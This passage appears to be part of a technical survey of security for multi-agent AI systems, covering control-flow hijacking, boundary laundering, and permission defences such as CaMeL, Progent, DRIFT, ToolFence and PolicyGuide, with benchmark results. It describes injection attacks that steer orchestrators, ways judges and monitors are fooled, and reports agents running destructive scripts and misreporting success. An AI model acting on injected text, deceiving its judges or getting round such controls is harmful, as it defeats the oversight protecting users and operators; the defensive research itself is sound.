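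A wrong label can also mislead the router. In one run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked an agent to free disk space with an installed skill whose script contained destructive commands. The candidate list labeled a weaker model as a frontier model, and the orchestrator gave that model the entire job without inspecting the script or asking anyone to check the work. The weaker model ran the script, which deleted a software cache, and the orchestrator accepted its report that there were no problems. One run is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that the candidate list needs protection, since a router has no independent way to tell which model a name refers to.

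The choice of model matters even when the label is correct. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex, with their own sub-agent features. In Claude Code, Opus 5 had to delegate to sub-agents running the smaller Haiku 4.5. Both products resisted explicit injected instructions in every test, but the weakest agent determined the error rate of the whole system. A router that sends subtasks to cheaper models to save money therefore also affects the system's security.

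### Control-flow hijacking

*Steered misrouting* happens when hostile content influences the router's choice. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) named this attack *control-flow hijacking* in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They distinguish the data that agents exchange from the metadata, such as status reports and error messages, that an orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. If a hostile document contains a plausible but false status report, the sub-agent that reads the document may pass the report on faithfully, and the orchestrator may respond by starting a more powerful sub-agent.

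This attack can work even when every model follows its instructions. Triedman and colleagues call the sub-agents confused deputies, because they make the attacker's request look like the output of a trusted agent. They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. Hostile web pages got these systems to run malicious code in 45–64% of attempts, averaged across models, while earlier kinds of indirect injection almost never did. In several cases the system found a way to run harmful code after one of its sub-agents had refused.

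A preset order of agents was vulnerable too. A fixed order guarantees every agent a turn, including any that can run code. The refund desk has a similar weakness, since Payment is part of its normal route. A fixed route helps only if each stage also checks what the sub-agent is about to do.

Restricting which agents may start sub-agents doesn't solve the problem either. In Google's Gemini assistant, only the orchestrator may start them, but *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) found that text returned by one agent could still steer the orchestrator into launching another.

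Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured steered misrouting separately. Their system had an orchestrator and five specialists for analysing financial documents. Attempts to make the orchestrator send work to an unsuitable agent succeeded 32% of the time. They grouped these with attempts to corrupt its combined results or keep it from stopping, and tested several defences against the whole group:

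| Defence | Attacks on the orchestrator that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 28% |
| Filtering messages between agents | 22% |
| Signing messages and recording their origin | 18% |
| Limiting each agent to the tools for its role | 16% |
| Flagging departures from expected communication | 4.5% |
| All of these together | 3.4% |

Limiting tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, yet more than half of the attacks on the orchestrator still worked. The orchestrator could send a task to the wrong agent, which then used its own permitted tools. The exact rates may not apply to current systems. Paul and Nandy used models from the GPT-4o generation and reported the highest rate among three models for each attack. They tried a fixed set of 50 texts per attack, and an attacker who adapted the texts to the defences might succeed more often.

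### Graphs of permitted calls

The most effective single defence in that test was a monitor that compared agents' messages with a graph of which agents may message which others, and also looked for unusual volumes and content. The monitor ran alongside the workflow and could only read messages, so something else had to stop the bad ones. An orchestrator can enforce the same graph by refusing to start any sub-agent that the graph does not allow to follow the current one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, includes such limits on downstream calls among the existing defences.

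In the skill graph of *Omni-IO Skills* (2026), each skill belongs to one of three levels and may call only skills at lower levels. Calls therefore can't form a loop, and every workflow eventually ends. But the rule doesn't account for whether a particular call suits the task.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) puts more information in the graph. Each node is a goal with its own authorised tools, and an edge between two goals means that the second can't start until the first is complete. Each node also has a test on the parameters and current state, and specifies whether the goal may repeat. At the refund desk, Payment would depend on Verification and could run only once per case. The design assumes that attackers can't alter the graph, and it was not tested against attackers who adapt to it.

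The refund desk's transition table already works as a permitted call graph. It limits a hijacked router to the listed routes, but one of those routes skips fraud review by going from Verification to Payment.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the component that chooses which sub-agent runs. CaMeL, a defence for single agents, splits the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model handles untrusted data, such as emails or web pages, but has no tools. The program passes data between steps without showing it to the planning model, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a call to the plan.

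In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues asked whether a system is safe when every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built an orchestrator with two sub-agents, one to query a database of job applicants and another to send messages. The database contained an injected instruction, which did not change the orchestrator's plan or the database agent's plan. But the orchestrator then included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as trusted. The messaging agent's planning model read the injected instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

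They also prove that the problem extends beyond this example. Whenever an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data can start another agent, some user request will lead it to include that data in the other agent's instructions. If it can only report to a parent, the parent can include the data in the instructions for a later call. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to follow such requests. It shows that a vulnerable request exists, not that ordinary requests are usually vulnerable.

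Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into a message, which contains instructions, and a set of variables, which contains anything derived from tool results. The receiving agent's planning model sees the message but not the contents of the variables. Code tracks where each value came from and keeps values derived from tools out of the message, so the orchestrator's model can't undo the separation by mistake.

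Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model and setting:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
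| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These are the strongest results among the defences against hijacking, but most of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. Moving to multi-CaMeL removed about nine successful attacks out of 4,745. A better argument for multi-CaMeL is that its protocol rules out boundary laundering by design, which explained all nine. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without any defence, which suggests that this benchmark is becoming too easy for the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of immunity, since attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test.

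The protection makes the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for an orchestrator and four sub-agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's result, because the planning model must write code to handle the output before seeing any of it.

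Hostile data can still influence which branch of the plan runs. For example, the refund desk's plan might be to run fraud review if the history looks suspicious and otherwise go to Payment. Hostile data can't add a call that changes the customer's profile, but it might cause the quarantined model to classify the history as normal, so that the workflow skips fraud review while still following its plan.

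### When a needed check never runs

Least privilege is mainly about preventing unnecessary access, but a router can also do harm by not activating a sub-agent when it is needed. The expected-scope formula favors this mistake because it treats lower scores as better. A router that never activates fraud review has p = 0 and the lowest possible score, 23.

Anyone is also less likely to notice a skipped review than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary review exposes a customer's address to one more model and delays the refund, and the customer may complain. If the router skips a necessary review, the fraudster gets the money and has no reason to complain. The shop's records show a normal case, with every request inside its scope.

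The shop can find these omissions by sending a random sample of the skipped cases to fraud review. If the router activates the review for 10% of cases and the shop samples 5% of the rest, the total share reviewed becomes 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.145. Expected scope rises from 23.8 to 24.16 pairs, a small increase that lets the shop estimate how much fraud the router misses. Code should draw the sample, because an attacker who can steer the router could otherwise steer the sample too. A fixed rule can require the review for known warning signs, such as a fourth refund in 60 days, without using the model.

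### PolicyGuide and skipped steps

Other steps are harder to put into a rule because they depend on a conversation. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second model to detect when an agent skips one. Before the system goes into service, a language model turns the company's policy into a graph of required steps, and people check the graph. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier model reads the policy, the tool descriptions, the graph, the conversation and a saved record of each open request. It follows the graph from the saved position until it finds a step that hasn't happened, then tells the agent what to do about it.

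The verifier also decides when the agent may use a tool that changes something. Each such tool has its own authorisation point in the graph, and the verifier enables the tool once it judges that the earlier steps are complete. It should accept facts about eligibility only from tool results, but it can rely on the customer's messages for what the customer wants. Code stores the verifier's answer and rejects any step or tool that doesn't exist. The verifier is a model, so it can still be wrong about whether a step is complete.

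Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The average score over the three domains rose from 0.42 to 0.62, mostly because of telecom, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. In over half of the telecom requirements, one step must follow the outcome of another, compared with under 5% in the other two domains. The improvement in retail was not statistically significant.

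PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same researchers, checks the conversation only when the agent tries to change something. It scored just 0.20 on telecom. By the time the agent attempts a change, it may already have skipped a diagnosis or given the customer the wrong instruction, and some telecom tasks don't require the agent to change anything.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent reached the right outcome and performed every required step in order in 160 telecom runs. It did both in 17.5% of runs without guidance and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Giving the agent the graph but no separate verifier did not improve its success on tasks that required a change in any of the three domains, which suggests that knowing the procedure was not enough for the agent to follow it reliably.

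In another test, simulated airline customers made false claims to get changes the policy forbids. They succeeded in 20% of attempts against the unguided agent, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. The test had only 20 tasks with four attempts each, so the difference between PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide was about three attempts. The verifier cost between 34 and 56 cents per task and made conversations more than five times as long.

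PolicyGuide stops only the first call that attempts an unauthorised change after each customer message. It runs the verifier again to correct the agent, then turns the block off until the customer's next message. If Payment requested a refund too early, PolicyGuide would stop the request, but an immediate second request would go through. PolicyGuide also lets the agent continue if the verifier fails with an error. For deployments that need stricter control, Kang and colleagues suggest intercepting repeated attempts and refusing changes when the verifier fails.

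## Language models that write or judge permissions

The refund desk's router chooses among five sub-agents whose scopes people wrote in advance. Nobody can write them ahead of time for a general assistant, whose users can type any request, so several research groups let a language model decide what an agent may do.

Systems use language models to control permissions in two ways. In *policy writing*, a model reads the user's task and writes a set of rules before the agent has read any outside data. Code then checks every call against those rules. In *judging*, a model approves or denies each request as the agent makes it. A bad policy does harm throughout the task, but people can inspect it before the agent starts. A judge can respond to situations nobody foresaw, but it has to be right every time, and the agent may have read hostile text by then.

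### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language in which both people and models can write policies. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it under certain conditions on the arguments, and specifies a fallback for refused calls. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. When the agent calls a tool, code first checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool and refuses the call if one applies. Otherwise, it permits the call only if an allowing rule applies, so Progent follows default deny.

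The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. By default, Progent returns a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to continue the user's task another way. The agent may then waste only one call on an injected instruction instead of failing the whole task. In a test with a medical-records agent, a hand-written rule forbade deleting the database, and after the refusal the agent rewrote its code to do what the user had asked.

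Suppose Verification has found that order 1182, for 90 dollars, is due a full refund. In a simplified version of Progent's language, the policy for Payment could be:

```
forbid issue_refund when amount > 200
       fallback: ask a manager
allow  issue_refund when order_id == "1182"
                     and card_token == "tok_5f"
                     and amount <= 90
```

A person writes the forbidding rule for all cases, and the model writes the allowing rule for this case. If the model mistakenly wrote 900 instead of 90, any refund above 200 dollars would still go to a manager. The payment agent can't send email or read a profile because no rule allows it. But the conditions cover only one call at a time, so two 90-dollar refunds would both pass unless the policy changed between them.

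Progent checks people's general rules first and applies the model's rules only to calls that the general ones don't cover, so the model can't undo a general prohibition. Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the combined policy never allows a call outside the set that the general policy allows. Their algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because the model's rules can allow a call that the general rules don't mention. The model also can't undo a general permission. If the shop allowed all its agents to read profiles, a model-written policy could not take that access away from an agent that didn't need it.

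### Changing a policy during the task

A precise policy often depends on facts that become available only after the agent has started. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking assistant to send money to Apple, and the assistant must first look up the account number. The initial policy can't specify that account, so it has to allow payments to any account or to none.

Progent can therefore revise the policy after each call. A model first decides whether the call might require a revision. Its input includes the user's request, the tools and the call, but not the call's result. A model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if the first answer is yes.

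Code then compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a *narrowing* if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if it allows nothing the old policy refused. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would accept and P would reject. If there are none, the new policy takes effect immediately. Otherwise it is an expansion, and it needs approval from a person or from a setting the developer has chosen. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

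Monotonic confinement limits the agent's power, but it doesn't make the policy correct. Suppose Payment's initial policy allowed refunds to any card. A hostile tool result could cause the model to narrow the policy to the attacker's card, and the solver would accept the change because the old policy already allowed that card. The initial policy therefore has to be narrow for any action that moves money.

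### DRIFT's planned sequence

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the order of calls, which Progent's rules don't specify. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of function calls that should complete the task. It also writes a checklist for each call, with the required parameters and the earlier results they depend on. If an employee asked a single agent to refund order 1182, the sequence might be read order, read delivery, issue refund, send email. The checklist for the refund would require order number 1182 and the card token returned by the first call.

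The checklist catches attacks that use an expected function in an unexpected way. In DRIFT's example, a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, and an attacker injects an instruction to book one from London to New York. Both require the booking function, so checking the sequence alone would not distinguish them.

DRIFT can allow calls that depart from the planned sequence. A model classifies the unplanned function as *read*, *write* or *execute*, where execute means dealing with an outside party, for example by sending an email. DRIFT approves unplanned reads automatically. For writes and executes, a model judges whether the call serves the user's request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan, and if not, it asks the user. DRIFT therefore starts by writing a policy and uses judging when the plan is incomplete. Another model, the isolator, searches each tool result for instructions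 that conflict with the user's request, and code removes them before the result enters the agent's memory.

Approving reads because they change nothing makes sense if the aim is to prevent hijacked payments, but it suits least privilege poorly. At the refund desk, Verification could read a customer's postal address, which could then end up in an email that the plan allows.

### ToolFence's contract

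*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file. A hostile message from another source tells the agent to use a different account. The tool and the amount are the ones the user wanted, and the account number can look ordinary, so the only sign of the attack is where that number came from.

ToolFence makes that source part of the permission. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and a list of tools that the operator has reviewed, and compiles a *contract*. Each entry permits one kind of call and specifies the source of every argument. A *fixed* argument must match a value in the user's request or in a trusted record. A *derived* argument must appear in the output of a named tool during the same session. The agent may choose any value for a *free* argument, which is suitable only for harmless details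 such as the wording of a note. (These are simplified names for ToolFence's categories.)

For the same refund, Payment's entry could look like this:

```
tool:        issue_refund
effect:      payment
order_id:    fixed, from the case record
card_token:  derived, from read_order, field card_token
amount:      derived, from read_order, field order_total
stage:       after Verification
uses:        1
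```

Code replaces the effect the model wrote with the one on the operator's list, so a payment that the model labels as a read is still treated as a payment. The code also reserves the single use before sending the refund. If the payment service doesn't report an outcome, the use stays reserved until the shop finds out what happened. This prevents the double refund the Progent-style rule would have allowed.

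ToolFence normally treats the user's request as trusted. At the refund desk, that would let a customer choose the refund, so the contract's values have to come from the shop's records.

If the compiler leaves out a call that the task needs, ToolFence has a separate model decide whether to add an entry for it. This judge receives the user's request, the tool, its effect and the required source of each argument, but not the agent's proposed values. If it approves, the agent must request the call again, and code checks the actual values. ToolFence also stores the form of approved entries, without their values, for later sessions. This saves time, but mistaken approvals can also be reused.

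### Judging each request

A judge needs some idea of what the task should involve. *Task-based access control* attaches permissions to a task, not to a person or a role, and withdraws them when the task ends. Suppose task T has steps s₁ to sₙ, and N(s) is the set of field-endpoint pairs that step s needs. The task's permission set can be written as

Perm(T) = N(s₁) ∪ N(s₂) ∪ … ∪ N(sₙ).

For an ordinary refund, the shop has already listed these pairs. For a task nobody has planned, a model judge has to estimate them. It can also estimate the risk r of the request and its own uncertainty u, the probability that its judgement is wrong. A simple decision rule is:

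```
refuse        if the request is outside the estimated Perm(T)
ask a person  if it is inside, but r > r_max or u > u_max
grant         otherwise
```

The uncertainty threshold should depend on how much money a wrong grant would lose. If a wrongly granted request would lose L dollars and asking a person costs C dollars, granting is cheaper on average when u × L < C, or u < C/L. If a review costs 3 dollars, the judge should grant a 90-dollar refund by itself only if u is below 3.3%. For the 240-dollar coat, the limit would be 1.25%.

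This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of u. Developers can ask the model how confident it is, but its answer may have little relation to how often it is wrong. They can also ask the same question several times and count the disagreements, which detects inconsistency but misses a mistake that all the answers share. Li and colleagues make this objection to SecInfer, a defence that compares several candidate actions. If every candidate comes from a context with the same injected text, they may all contain the attacker's account number. The estimate is therefore least reliable when someone is trying to deceive the judge.

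ToolFence's judge uses no numerical threshold. Its prompt includes the sentence "If you are unsure, deny", and instructs it to be suspicious of an important value that the agent appears to have invented. In one mode, the judge can also withhold a call and name a read-only tool that would supply a missing fact. This is often better than a refusal, since a judge may be unsure only because the agent hasn't looked something up yet. But the rule to deny when unsure is only in the prompt, and no code measures whether the judge is unsure. A judge that is confident but wrong about a call's safety will still approve it.

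Li and colleagues compared a judge on every call with ToolFence's contract. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, and placed hostile text in both tool results and the agents' stored memory:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
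| Judge on every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| Contract, with a judge for missing entries | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| Contract, no judge | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| Contract and judge, but no checks on argument sources | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |

A judge on every call was nearly as effective against attacks as the full system, but it took twice as long. The contract provided almost all the security, since removing its judge left the attack rate about the same. The judge instead helped agents complete tasks. Without it, they completed fewer than they did with no defence, because the compiler had left out calls they needed. The checks on argument sources mattered most for security, and dropping them let nearly five times as many attacks succeed.

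### Results with hand-written and model-written policies

The next table gives the main results for each system. MCPTox hides hostile instructions in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads them across several records that an agent reads during a long task.

| System | Who wrote the task's policy | Benchmark and agent's model | Attack success, without → with | Task success when not attacked, without → with |
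|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | People | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 0% | little change |
| Progent | Model | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | little change |
| Progent | Model, with reads generally allowed by people | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | little change |
| DRIFT | Model | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 1.4% | 63.6% → 57.3% |
| ToolFence | Model | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
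| ToolFence | Model | ASB, Qwen3-max | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| ToolFence | Model | MCPTox, Qwen3-max | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| ToolFence | Model | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

The systems can't be ranked from these rows, because the researchers used different models and attack texts. The two ASB results for Progent are a fairer comparison. The hand-written policy stopped every attack because it listed the tools the developer trusted, while the attacks relied on tools that an attacker had added. When a model wrote the policy, it had to guess which tools were genuine. In an earlier version of the experiment, most of its failures involved hostile tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubted that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

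The quality of a model-written policy also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues evaluated DRIFT, they also ran Progent with GPT-4o-mini, and 9.4% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 15.8% on ASB. As developers of a rival system, they may not have set Progent up as well as its own developers would. But Shi and colleagues had already found in the first version of their paper that policy updates by weaker models, including GPT-4o-mini, made attacks more successful. The agents in these tests all run on models well behind the current ones, which probably write better policies and may also resist more attacks without a policy.

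Only one of these tests involved several agents. Shi and colleagues built a system with a coordinator and six specialists, including one for banking and one for email and files. Progent blocked more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. They applied one policy to the whole system because all the agents worked for the same user. Progent can also give each sub-agent its own policy, which would suit the refund desk better because a shared rule that lets Payment issue a refund doesn't by itself prevent another sub-agent from issuing one.

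Li and colleagues measured ToolFence's delay on 200 AgentDojo tasks. ToolFence raised the average time by 63%, from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, while CaMeL took 81.7 seconds. For DRIFT, Li and colleagues counted tokens, the units of text that a model processes. DRIFT used 2.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and Progent used 3.2 times as many. More tokens usually mean a longer wait, but token counts don't measure the delay itself.

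### Attackers who know about the defence

Shi and colleagues tested three attacks adapted to Progent. Besides the usual injected instruction, the attacks included text meant to make the model allow the attacker's tools when it updated the policy. To imitate a careless user, the approver accepted every expansion of the policy. In the first version of the paper, attack success rose from 2.2% to 4.0%. The small increase is encouraging, but someone with more time might find a better attack than these three.

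The DRIFT paper aims its adapted attacks at the isolator, which it treats as the only component an attacker could target. A hand-written text that told the isolator to find no conflicting instructions raised attack success from 1.4% to 2.1%. An automated search for better texts reached 2.0%, but it optimised them on only a few cases. The validator should have been tested separately, because it judges calls that the agent proposes, and an attacker who has hijacked the agent can influence those calls.

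Li and colleagues did not test attacks designed against ToolFence. An automated attacker had refined the AgentLAB texts against a different model, and the texts then stayed the same. ToolFence's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is less impressive because two other defences in the comparison, CaMeL and AttriGuard, also reached 0%. The AgentLAB result is more informative, because 29.4% of those attacks succeeded even though nobody had adapted them to ToolFence.

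### Vague tasks and broad policies

A model can write a narrow policy only if the task is specific. In the first version of Progent's evaluation, 9.7% of attacks on the banking agent succeeded under the initial policies, partly because some users' requests were vague and the model allowed too much. Updating the policies during the task lowered this to 2.8% by adding details the requests had left out, such as the right account number.

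At the refund desk, an instruction like "sort out order 1182" could justify a refund, a replacement or a change of address. A model writing a policy to cover every possibility would allow all three. Because the work is split into stages, Payment's policy needs to cover only a refund, so the shop can give the policy writer that narrow purpose instead of the customer's whole problem.

A specific request can also be wrong. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence's checks on 285 unauthorised calls, and the full set of checks wrongly accepted five. All five came from one banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking the number's source could not catch the error, because the number came from the permitted source.

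The same experiment measured how much each check contributed. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, checking only the tool let through 89.3% of unauthorised calls. Adding the argument sources reduced this to 84.5%, adding the workflow stage to 45.2%, and adding the number of uses to 6.0%. No setting refused a legitimate call. The stage and the number of uses look more valuable partly because the researchers added many wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test. The shares would differ in a real workflow, but double refunds are realistic enough to justify counting uses.

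### Untrusted results that change permissions

Updates make a policy more precise, but they also give hostile data a way to influence it. Progent hides the tool result from the model that decides whether an update is needed. If that model decides one is, a second query has to read the result, because it contains the account number needed for the update. The solver can detect that the proposed policy expands permissions but not whether the expansion serves the user, so its warning has no effect if the approver accepts every proposal.

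ToolFence is stricter. A tool result can supply a value that the contract already asks for, but it can't create a new entry. An attacker can still get in through the judge. On AgentLAB, the hostile text was spread across records that together made a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task. Li and colleagues report that the judge could then approve overly broad permissions, even without seeing an obvious command. The agent had already been misled, so its request looked like the next sensible step.

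A judge also has to read something produced by the agent it is judging, at least the agent's choice of tool. ToolFence's judge for individual calls sees the arguments too, with excerpts of up to 400 characters from their sources. An excerpt can confirm that an account number appears in a bill, but it also gives whoever wrote the bill a chance to influence the judge. ToolFence reduces this danger by using code to label each value as coming from the user, a tool or the agent itself. The judge can rely on that label even if the excerpt contains false information.

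### Answers that vary

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request, but a model may not, so an agent that is refused may get approval by asking again. If a judge wrongly approves a certain improper refund 20% of the time, three independent tries have about a 49% chance of at least one approval. Inconsistent judgments can also disrupt legitimate work. If the judge refuses 2% of legitimate calls, a task with ten such calls has an 18% chance of at least one false denial.

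The shop could store each refusal and return it when the agent repeats the request. But an agent that changes the amount by a cent would get a new decision unless code treated the two requests as the same. This is less of a problem when the model writes a policy, because it makes most of its choices once. Two identical refunds may still get different policies, and an employee would have trouble explaining to a customer why only one went through.

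### Keeping the judge away from hostile text

Defenders of these systems reply that a model is much harder to steer if it reads only trusted input. This is why all three systems write their first policy before the agent reads any outside data, and why ToolFence's judge for missing entries doesn't see the proposed values. An attacker can still influence what a hijacked agent requests, but can't pass arguments to the judge directly. Progent's revised evaluation gives this reply some support. The initial policies alone, without any updates based on tool results, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

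The difficulty is that trusted input often doesn't contain what the task needs. DRIFT's developers measured the cost by adding its parts one at a time:

| Parts in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.6% |
| Planner | 2.1% | 43.2% |
| Planner and validator | 5.4% | 58.5% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The plan written in advance was secure, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks with it. Allowing changes to the plan recovered most of those tasks but more than doubled the attack rate, which the isolator brought back down. Li and colleagues found that the fixed plan did about as well as the flexible one on tasks with one or two calls, but much worse on tasks with three or more. Progent showed a similar pattern on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where updates raised task success from 61.9% to 90.5% in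 the first version of the evaluation.

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions written by an outsider. In one of ToolFence's examples, a website emails the user a login code with instructions on where to enter it. An agent that ignored all such instructions could not log in. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks like this, every defence that DRIFT's developers tested did poorly, including their own, and CaMeL completed no tasks.

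The refund desk can work under tighter restrictions, because an ordinary refund takes only a few known calls. Like the router, a model that writes or judges Payment's permissions can work without the customer message. It would then lack the fact that the customer with the 240-dollar coat has closed her card account, which she mentions only in her message, so her case would have to go to human review.

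## Combining fixed rules with model decisions

Sending every unusual refund to an employee is safe but slow. Letting a language model decide alone is faster, but anyone who deceives the model can get money out of the shop. Most designs therefore use both fixed rules and a model, and how they combine the two decisions determines what an attacker gains by controlling the model.

### Four arrangements

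A system can require both the fixed rules and the model to permit a request, or accept it if either does. The rules can also permit some requests outright, forbid others, and leave the rest to the model. Finally, the rules can set the largest scope a stage may ever have and let the model choose a smaller one.

| Arrangement | Requests that go through | If an attacker fully controls the model |
|---|---|---|
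| Both must agree | R ∩ M | R |
| Either suffices | R ∪ M | every request |
| The model decides what the rules leave open | Y ∪ (M \ N) | everything outside N |
| The model narrows a ceiling | C ∩ M | C |

(M \ N is everything in M that is not in N.)

Requiring the rules and the model to agree has the same formula as using the rules as a ceiling, but the rules serve different purposes. When both must agree on a refund, the rules check the order, card and amount, so they allow little besides the refund the customer is owed. A ceiling has to suit every case, so it is looser, for instance "up to 200 dollars, to a card on record". The model is supposed to narrow it to the case at hand, but an attacker who controls the model can do anything the ceiling allows.

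An attacker might also make the model refuse every request. Under a ceiling or mutual agreement, all work then stops, while a system that permits some requests outright can still carry those out. *RAISE* (2026), which concerns language models that write access policies, gives an example with both a minimum and a maximum on what the policy permits. The policy must let a finance manager pay an approved invoice during business hours, and it must never let anyone issue a payment outside those hours.

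When a model decides the cases the rules leave open, the system can be almost as strict as a ceiling or as loose as accepting either answer. If the rules permit nothing outright, N alone defines a ceiling. If they forbid nothing, N is empty and the model can permit any request. Anyone assessing such a system should therefore look first at what its rules forbid. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version that checks the forbidding rules, then the permitting rules, and sends any remaining requests to a person instead of a model.

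A ceiling protects the shop only if nothing during the run can raise it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) includes this in the definition, so that only a fresh grant from the user may raise the ceiling, regardless of any evidence of the agent's competence or good record. An agent may earn more freedom below the ceiling, but the conditions there provide no security if the agent can fabricate the evidence needed to meet them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading model with a limited safety assessment. One organisation might forbid it to place orders, while another might allow practice trades with value limits and human confirmation. Neither policy can let the model exceed the ceiling its owner declared.

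### What a second check does to the error rate

The figures in this part are invented. Suppose the rules permit 2% of illegitimate requests and the model permits 10%. The rules also refuse 1% of legitimate requests, and the model refuses 5%. If their errors are independent, requiring both to approve a request lets through 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of illegitimate requests, while requiring only one approval lets through 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%.

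Requiring both the fixed rules and the model to approve each request improves security but causes more false denials, because either one can block a legitimate request. The false denial rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95%, so a run with 20 legitimate requests has a 0.9405²⁰ ≈ 29% chance of finishing without a false denial.

The next table makes two more assumptions. When the model decides open cases, the rules leave 20% of all requests to the model, and the rules and the model each have their usual error rates on the requests they decide. The ceiling permits 30% of illegitimate requests and refuses no legitimate ones.

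| Arrangement | Illegitimate requests permitted | The same, if an attacker controls the model | Legitimate requests refused | Runs of 20 without a false denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 2% | 2% | 1% | 82% |
| Model alone | 10% | 100% | 5% | 36% |
| Both must agree | 0.2% | 2% | 5.95% | 29% |
| Either suffices | 11.8% | 100% | 0.05% | 99% |
| Model decides open cases | 3.6% | 21.6% | 1.8% | 70% |
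| Model narrows a ceiling | 3% | 30% | 5% | 36% |

The row overstates how good a compromise it is to let the model decide the cases the rules leave open. Rules usually leave a case open because it is hard, so the model would probably make more mistakes on those cases than it does on average.

The 0.2% is also optimistic because it assumes that the model's errors are independent of the rules' errors. The true rate is 0.02 × q, where q is the share of the rules' wrong permissions that the model repeats. With independent errors, q is 10%. If the model repeats 60% of the rules' wrong permissions, the rate is 1.2%, and if it repeats them all, the rate is 2% and the model adds no protection. The rate of false denials stays between 5% and 6% however much the errors overlap, so the second check causes nearly as many additional false denials for the shop even when it provides no benefit.

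Overlap is likely when both checks rely on the same facts. If Verification wrongly reports that the warehouse has received the coat, a rule that requires a returned item will permit the refund, and so will a model that reads the same report. In *ActGov* (2026), a model reads the context and chooses values from a fixed list, and fixed rules then determine the result from those values. The rules are exact, but they give the wrong answer if the model chooses the wrong value. ActGov also has records that code computes directly from the system's state. At the refund desk, `paid` could be such a record, while "the item arrived damaged" would probably come from a model's reading of the complaint.

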